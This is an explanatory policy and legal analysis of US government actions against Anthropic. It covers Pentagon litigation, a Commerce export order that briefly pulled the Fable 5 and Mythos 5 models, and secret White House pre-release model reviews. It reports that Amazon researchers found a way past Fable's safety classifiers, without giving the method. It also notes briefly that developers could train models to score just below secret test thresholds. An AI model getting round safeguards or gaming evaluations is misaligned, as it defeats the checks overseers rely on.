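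Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned subcontractors in his memorandum, and that ordinary rules already cover them. Contractors generally may not give a subcontract worth more than $45,000 to a company that the government has suspended or debarred (formally excluded from federal contracts). That rule has an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might allow some uses of Claude, so the government's worry had some basis. But suspension and debarment have established procedures for hearing the company. The Pentagon could also have added terms to particular contracts forbidding anyone to use Claude for the work. It did not explain at the time why such measures would fail, although both statutes required it to consider them.

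People and groups from across the political spectrum filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They included 149 former judges, former service secretaries and retired officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. They also included the Foundation for American Innovation, which had criticised federal AI safety guidance from the right, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, whose lawyers at BCLP (2026) argued that the designation violated the First Amendment. The briefs are not evidence of motive, but the range of supporters makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's complaint as partisan.

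### The four questions

The Pentagon announced its contract clause seven weeks before the deadline and applied it to all AI suppliers, which counts in its favour. It gave no such warning about the designation. Its 2012 instructions for the first statute described sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", so an American contractor reading them would not have learned that openly refusing a contract term could get it designated a security risk.

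The government conceded that rival models were just as opaque as Anthropic's, yet it did not designate their makers. Hegseth said the other suppliers were not in the same position because they had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The ideal comparison would be a developer that refused the clause but said nothing in public, but there was none. The closest is OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. If the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had rejected from Anthropic, that would be strong evidence that it singled Anthropic out, but Lin's judgment does not settle what OpenAI's contract allowed.

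Trump and Hegseth gave reasons immediately, but these were mostly about arrogance and ideology. The technical reasons came three days later, and Anthropic learned of them only after it had sued.

**Timely review.** Lin acted quickly, suspending the broad measures 17 days after Anthropic filed its case. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months and left the exclusion in force. On the Pentagon's original timetable, staff would have finished removing Claude about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

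The evidence of retaliation is strong for the government-wide ban and the order to private companies, because officials offered no security reason for either that held up at a hearing. It is weaker for the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic, which the refusal of a contract term could explain. It is even less certain that the retaliation was partisan. Trump used partisan language, and Amodei told his staff that the government disfavoured Anthropic partly for not supporting Trump. But Lin based her ruling on the company's criticism of the government's AI policy and did not decide its separate claim of viewpoint discrimination.

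### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. An "en banc" rehearing brings in the court's other active judges and can overturn a panel's decision. The main dispute is over the word "manipulate". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

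Federal appeals courts grant few such petitions, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one was likely to succeed. He counted three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20. If the petition fails, Anthropic could still turn to the Supreme Court. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force until a court intervenes.

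## The export order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, while both lawsuits over the Pentagon's blacklisting were still pending, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreigners its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreigners, so it cut off every customer's access to both models for 18 days. The Pentagon had to show a court its memorandum and emails, but Commerce published nothing. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic's posts, leaked letters and unnamed people on both sides.

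### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations for cyber defence. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

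Security officials were already uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to get access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Anthropic withdrew that company's access when the government asked, but the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

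Amazon's researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said he worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw or fix the model and that it refused. People close to Anthropic say the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. They deny that Anthropic refused to fix anything. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that the sides also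 contradict each other on whether Amodei was away at a wellness retreat.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### Why every customer lost access

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Bloomberg, 2026). Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

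Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many people also reach its models through other companies' software, which sends requests automatically, and never log in to Anthropic themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that these connections could also count as exports. Because the order took effect immediately and violations carried criminal penalties, a complete shutdown of the two models was the only safe way to comply. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

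### The negotiations

That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many specialists think no developer can build those yet.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and to its own foreign employees, but he left Fable 5 blocked. He wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

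By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Which of these satisfied Commerce has not been made public. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's worry about foreign access.

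### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the department's regulations, its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a public proposal or comment period.

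Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that they often precede broader, public restrictions. The secrecy and speed make sense because a buyer who knew a ban was coming could stock up.

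Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the 2018 Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section. The other is a regulation that allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

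Lutnick went further than the chip letters in two ways. A chip letter typically names a customer or a destination. Lutnick covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies, by relying on a rule about a short list of hostile countries. He also treated using a model as receiving it, although a person who types a question to Fable gets an answer and the model stays on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners.

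Commerce had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government can argue that access to a model leaks part of the technology, because competitors can send it huge numbers of questions and train a copy on its replies, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out a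 better argument, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon. That could justify restricting dangerous answers. To justify cutting off every foreigner from every answer, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones.

### Few routes to court

A company ordered to withdraw a product would normally challenge the agency's reasoning under the APA. But Congress exempted nearly all functions under the 2018 export control Act from the APA's rules on rulemaking and judicial review. Commerce's order therefore did not have to pass the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which had helped Anthropic against the Pentagon.

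A company can still argue that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond his legal powers, but this is hard to prove. Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) summarises the case of a Xinjiang spinning mill that Commerce had barred from receiving American exports over alleged forced labour. The mill argued that the Act did not allow export restrictions on human rights grounds. Judge Katsas (2022), who later wrote the majority opinion upholding the Pentagon's exclusion, considered whether Commerce had broken "clear and mandatory" limits, a test that requires more than showing that the official's reading of the law is doubtful. The mill lost its bid for an injunction.

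Anthropic's best *ultra vires* argument might have been about procedure. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick that the section on emerging technologies requires interagency consultation and public notice, and asked whether he had complied. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review. He explained that is-informed letters do not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the letters, but Lutnick had also relied on the section about emerging technologies.

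The exemption covers only the APA, so Anthropic could also have sued on constitutional grounds, claiming retaliation for speech, as it did against the Pentagon, or a denial of due process. It negotiated instead. The company had filed confidentially to go public, and a long lawsuit over whether it could sell its best product would have come at a bad time.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on June 23. The American firm, which makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers, called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that no statute authorised the order, and that the executive needs clear authority from Congress to take on a question as large as the regulation of AI. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer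 Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on these arguments.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

The suspicion stems from the earlier feud with Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and still an adviser, had called the company "woke" and accused it of frightening the public to capture its regulators. Two days after the order, Hegseth boasted that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The boast probably reflects Hegseth's own feelings, but it is weak evidence of Lutnick's reasons, since Hegseth did not sign the letter.

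Remarks by officials closer to the decision are more troubling. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that those who had wanted to give it a chance now regretted it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking faulted the company for failing to "appreciate the ideological differences". The administration also resented Anthropic's choice of an outside expert, whom it viewed as a "radical Democrat".

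Part of this complaint is legitimate. A developer that dismisses a warning about its safeguards is a greater risk than one that acts on it, and officials may treat the two differently. They should not consider ideology or an expert's party when making that judgment. But these remarks came after the order, so they may reflect how officials talked about the dispute more than what caused it.

Two days before the order, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models. Amazon's report explains the order's date much better than the essay does, though a lawyer could point to the timing. Amodei also wanted the government to have power to block dangerous models, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", so his essay was hardly an attack on what Commerce was about to do.

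The strongest evidence of unequal treatment comes from Anthropic's tests of other models. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws Fable had found in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, said the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but other laboratories could repeat them.

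An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This answer has some merit, because the same weakness in a model's safeguards matters more when the model can do more harm. On this view, Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers extracted, while officials feared what somebody else might extract next.

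The disagreement is therefore about how far the technique got past the safeguards. Administration officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, whereas Anthropic says it unlocked only routine defensive work that the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI models (then called CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that its Secretary had treated as inadequate. But only Anthropic has publicly reported their opinion, and it has not said when they formed it.

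Several facts support the government. Anthropic itself had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. A researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) said that a company that describes its product "as a munition" will eventually find a government that believes it. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from hurting it. The National Security Agency was worried before the launch. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic since the spring, and Sacks and a White House official denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

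The quick reversal is also evidence against a grudge, though weak. An official who wanted to ruin Anthropic would be unlikely to have restored its models in under three weeks, but one who wanted to make the company more compliant might have. Stronger evidence is that on June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about a level of capability regardless of which company built the model. Still, the government sent Anthropic an order after its launch but only made a request of OpenAI, before launch and after two weeks of complaints that Anthropic had been singled out.

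The order's breadth is as consistent with haste as with hostility. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration and has criticised its treatment of Anthropic, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". His uncertainty is reasonable given the public evidence. The case that the order was retaliation is weaker than the one against the Pentagon, where an official had listed the company's hostility in the press among his reasons.

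### The papers that would settle it

Nobody has made Commerce produce an administrative record like the Pentagon's, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim". *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) puts twelve questions to Lutnick that effectively list what such a record should contain. In it, the four members of Congress also offer to hear secret material in a classified meeting.

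The most useful document would be the technical assessment he relied on, with its date. Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he named the testing centre as the place where Commerce does such work. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and Lutnick signed on Friday. An assessment completed before the letter, finding that the technique exposed abilities unique to Mythos, would largely clear him. If the assessment came later, or if the testers had already judged the safeguards strong, Kessler's account would look like pretext.

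Results for rival models would show whether the "Mythos bar" was based on measurement. The National Security Agency's advice from before June 9 would show whether officials had already decided on controls and were waiting for an opportunity to impose them, and whether they gave security reasons. Notes of the Friday calls would establish what officials told Anthropic and whether it refused to act. Messages between the White House, Commerce and the Pentagon would be the most important evidence of motive. If those messages show officials discussing only the safeguards, the theory of retaliation is doubtful, whatever Hegseth posted afterwards.

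### The four questions

Commerce had published no criteria for when a flaw in a model's safeguards justifies withdrawing the model. Its closest public guidance was the old advice on remote software, which weighed against the order. Mayer Brown notes that the department could instead list a new technology in a public holding category, so that every developer would know which technical features concern the government.

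Only Anthropic received a letter. The official's explanation about the Mythos bar may justify that, but it appeared in the press the day after the order, and the official was unnamed and gave no number. It is hard to distinguish a threshold from a decision about one company when officials first mention the threshold after acting and only that company's models have reached it.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason at the time was that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He gave no facts to support this, and Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

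No independent body reviewed the decision while the controls were in force. Commerce sent the letter without an interagency review, and Legion sued only a week before the controls ended. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a review agency created by statute could have checked Amazon's claim within 72 hours. Lutnick has reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments, and his department will judge whether it has.

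## White House review of new models before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from exporting its newest models, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government powerful models before releasing them. He explicitly stated in the order that this was not a licensing system. Within a month, though, OpenAI was holding back a new model until officials agreed to a general release. The administration has disclosed almost nothing about how it decides.

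### The order of June 2

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft in May, after it had already invited top AI executives. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found two notable differences between the versions. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, while the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

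Most of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns cyber defence. The order requires agencies to protect their own systems, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

Section 3, on new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to create secret tests of how well a model can hack, and to set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have crossed it, after consulting White House advisers and other officials. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will count. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive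 the model early and use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. Section 3 does not restrict the date of public release. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in another way, such as by helping to design a pathogen, would not become a covered model on that ground.

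Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3 and leaves their other powers intact. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models by letter on June 12, he relied on export control law, so he did not breach section 3(c). However, a developer who had read the provision ten days earlier would probably not have expected the restriction.

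Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer therefore cannot go to court merely because officials kept its model for 60 days instead of 30, or favoured a rival when choosing partners. Presidents routinely include this clause, and it does not stop a company suing under a statute or the Constitution.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to set the detailed terms on which developers would take part in the voluntary framework. On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

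Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a variety of smaller companies among those attending. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Both may be right, since a few small companies could have attended while most were left out. Forlini also found it unclear whether the text was final, despite the official's statement.

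The order lists the subjects the framework should cover, including confidentiality, security, intellectual property and protection against leaks by insiders. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that outsiders did not know who the trusted partners would be or whether allied governments could qualify.

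*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that it would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This exemption helps companies that publish such models, and Nvidia, whose chief executive champions them. He had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before, which invites suspicion that he lobbied for the exemption. Such lobbying would be closer to regulatory capture than to partisan favouritism, because the exemption covers every open-weight developer whatever its politics. A respectable reason for the exemption is that open models were still less capable than the best closed ones, but a developer can't withdraw an open model after release, which makes examining it beforehand more useful.

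### Requests for its release

Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Twenty-eight organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that the government might withhold some passages for security or confidentiality, but asked for the standards, requirements and structure. It also warned that rules known only to the largest developers would help those developers entrench themselves.

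In August, the non-profit group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also wants the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. On September 1 it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, as it announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). According to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the matter was urgent because Congress had until September 30 to renew legal protections that the government said it needed for Gold Eagle, a related programme for giving selected organisations access to new models. Legislators were therefore considering a law to support a programme without being able to read its terms.

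The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy said it would keep litigating and expected to agree on a timetable for further releases.

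### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

The best-documented review took place before the framework existed. In June OpenAI showed officials its plans for a new family of models, GPT-5.6, and the models' capabilities. It had intended to release them to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it gave them to a small group of partners instead and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company's notice and a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which began "Bad news". Altman said OpenAI was working with the government to make the models generally available as fast as it could. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day.

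The 13-day delay could have served a sensible purpose, because early access to a model that finds security flaws lets banks and software companies fix some of their own before attackers get it. Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily set up early-access programmes for partners, called Glasswing and Daybreak respectively.

However, the process does not match the order very well. Section 3 gives officials time with a model before trusted partners receive it. With GPT-5.6, the partners already had the model and the public was waiting for it, a stage that section 3 does not cover. Officials need legal authority for a request only if the company has no real choice but to comply, which is why Protect Democracy asked for the legal basis as well as the text.

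It is also unclear how much control officials had over the choice of partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, while Gao reports that officials had to approve access case by case. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a mid-July CNBC report in which two people familiar with the matter said that the administration was now dictating, through Gold Eagle, who could use new models from both companies. The White House said that participation was voluntary. If officials could reject partners, and were not merely told whom OpenAI had chosen, they had the power to favour one business over another.

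### The argument that this is licensing

De facto licensing means government approval that firms must obtain in practice though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that several steps together created such a system, though none did so alone. The administration sets standards for models, influences who gets them early and approves their general release. By restricting Anthropic, it has also shown what it can do to a company that displeases it. OpenAI saw this and agreed two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6. The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects to giving any president this power without a statute, and it thinks Trump's record of retaliation makes the danger worse.

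The libertarian Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion from a general dislike of regulation. It calls the review "a licensing system in disguise" and compares it with the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of medicines. Cato considers the FDA's process too burdensome for AI and open to political abuse, but thinks the White House review is worse in one respect. The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a law that Congress wrote. Under the White House review, an AI company has no public standard to meet, no published reasons to dispute and no route of appeal.

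Cato goes too far when it infers from the Fable episode that companies refusing these tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic said it had worked with government officials to test the model and had received assurances that it was safe. If so, taking part did not protect Anthropic, which is alarming in a different way, but the episode offers little evidence about what happens to a company that refuses.

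The administration's version of events, which Anthropic disputes, provides better support. If officials are right, the company refused a request to withdraw or fix Fable and received an order within hours. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described the arrangement to Gao as "soft compliance", because a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

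The label fits the few companies with the most capable closed models reasonably well. It fits smaller developers less well, and open-weight developers hardly at all if the reported exemption holds. No company has publicly declined to take part and released a covered model anyway, so nobody outside government knows what officials would do if one did. An informal licensing system need not be partisan, and there is much less evidence that this one is partisan than that it amounts to licensing.

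### What secrecy allows, and what has happened

The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical abuses. In one, the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. In the other, the president delays a company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. The second abuse would be hard to detect. A developer can lose customers during a delay of a few weeks when rivals release new models every few months, and officials could attribute the delay to further testing. The company might also not complain, because it will need the officials' goodwill when they review its next model.

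There is no public evidence that either has occurred. The only partner known to have lost access at the government's request is the South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. That is a security reason, even if the suspicion was wrong. Officials also delayed OpenAI's model, although OpenAI had signed a Pentagon contract within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. This is evidence against the theory that the review exists to punish the administration's critics.

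The first of the four questions has the clearest answer. The government published an outline of the procedure but kept the threshold secret, so a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by asking the officials who will review it. Outsiders can compare three cases. Anthropic lost its models for 18 days under an order, and OpenAI waited 13 days at the government's request. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini mentions no delay. Google's model may have been less dangerous, or Google may have got on better with the officials. The models' test scores would help show which explanation is right, but they are secret.

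The government also did not publish its reasons for first limiting GPT-5.6 and then clearing it. Cato complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. A company that agrees to a voluntary request has no order to challenge. It could argue that the request was in fact a threat, as the National Rifle Association did against New York's insurance regulator, but proving that would take far longer than 13 days. The arrangement gives officials ample room for favouritism and hides most of the evidence that could clear them of it.

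### The administration's defence

The administration's main answer is that developers take part by choice and that Trump expressly ruled out licensing. It also has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. Publishing the hacking tests would show attackers which abilities the government fears most and let developers train models to score just below the threshold. Giving defenders early access also makes sense, and someone has to choose which defenders get it.

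These arguments do not explain the secrecy of the framework. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not intend to publicise something merely because it was unclassified. That isn't a security reason, though it may be reasonable as a general rule. Publishing how long a review may last, who makes the final decision and how a company can object would not help an attacker. Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework secret "baffling".

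Since the autumn the administration has put more emphasis on companies policing themselves. On September 29 Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary pact that he described as "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and says the four-point plan relies on independent audits and internal controls. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies comply.

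The pact does not appear to have replaced the review. In mid-October Reuters still described government testing before release as part of the administration's approach. Critics therefore complain both that the government has too much power over AI companies and that it hardly regulates them. Both complaints can be true, because a government with few binding rules can still put strong pressure on particular companies. Without such rules, it is also harder to tell whether the government applies that pressure evenly.

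### Who tests the models

Impartial testers would offer some protection, because a technical finding that a model is dangerous limits what officials can plausibly claim about it. The obvious candidate is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the June order does not mention the centre. It gives the decision on covered models to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, and gives Commerce only a consulting role, through the centre's parent institute.

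According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews while they put the order into effect. Such reports would be valuable in a dispute like the one over Fable, where outsiders have only Anthropic's word for what the centre's researchers thought of the model's safeguards.

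Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an October report by The Information, a technology news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run the centre. An unnamed White House official said that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

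*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8 carried by ABC News, gave a fuller account. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. Its director had lost the job within days of starting in April, his successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was now running the centre as well. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

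The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. It added that he would ensure continued American leadership.

Some people think the new arrangement may help testers get more money and attention by giving them access to the White House. The coordination problem is also plausible, since Commerce, the Treasury, the NSA and two White House offices all take part in the review. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Nobody has produced an altered finding, but an informal reporting line leaves few written records, and with the public reports suspended, outsiders could not easily spot a change. The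 arrangement may also weaken legal review, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not bind the president and courts can more easily examine a decision that a department makes in its own name.

### Whether a US regulator can be independent

Congress has traditionally protected some regulators from this sort of pressure through removal protection, which allows the president to fire the head of an agency only for a reason set out in law, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The standard example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. It has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld the commissioners' protection after President Franklin Roosevelt fired one of them over policy.

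CAISI's director has no such protection from removal. The center belongs to a department whose Secretary the president can dismiss at any time, and the director's brief tenure in April shows how exposed the job is. Congress could not both protect the director from removal and give the director power to block dangerous models, because the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) that a single director with significant executive power must be removable at will. A protected AI regulator would therefore need to be a commission like the FTC, or a body with much weaker powers.

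Trump has tightened his control over commissions too. His executive order of February 18, 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, required independent regulators to send their significant draft rules to the White House for review and to follow his and the Attorney General's interpretation of the law. It also gave his budget director oversight of their priorities and spending. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. Under this order, an AI commission would have to clear its general rules with the White House even if the president could not fire its members, though a later president could revoke the order.

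A month later Trump fired both Democrats on the FTC. He accused neither of misconduct. He told one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in a letter that keeping her in office would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. She sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement. In September 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to keep her out of office while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*. In December it heard argument on whether the commissioners' protection from being fired is constitutional, whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and whether judges may reinstate a dismissed official at all. Most of the conservative justices seemed sympathetic to the president.

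The government argues partly on democratic grounds that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, whom voters can remove, unlike a commissioner. Independent officials can also be partisan, and a regulator with a grudge might be harder to stop if protected from dismissal. Slaughter's side relied on ninety years of precedent and on Congress's wish to have some laws enforced by people who do not fear being fired for an unwelcome decision.

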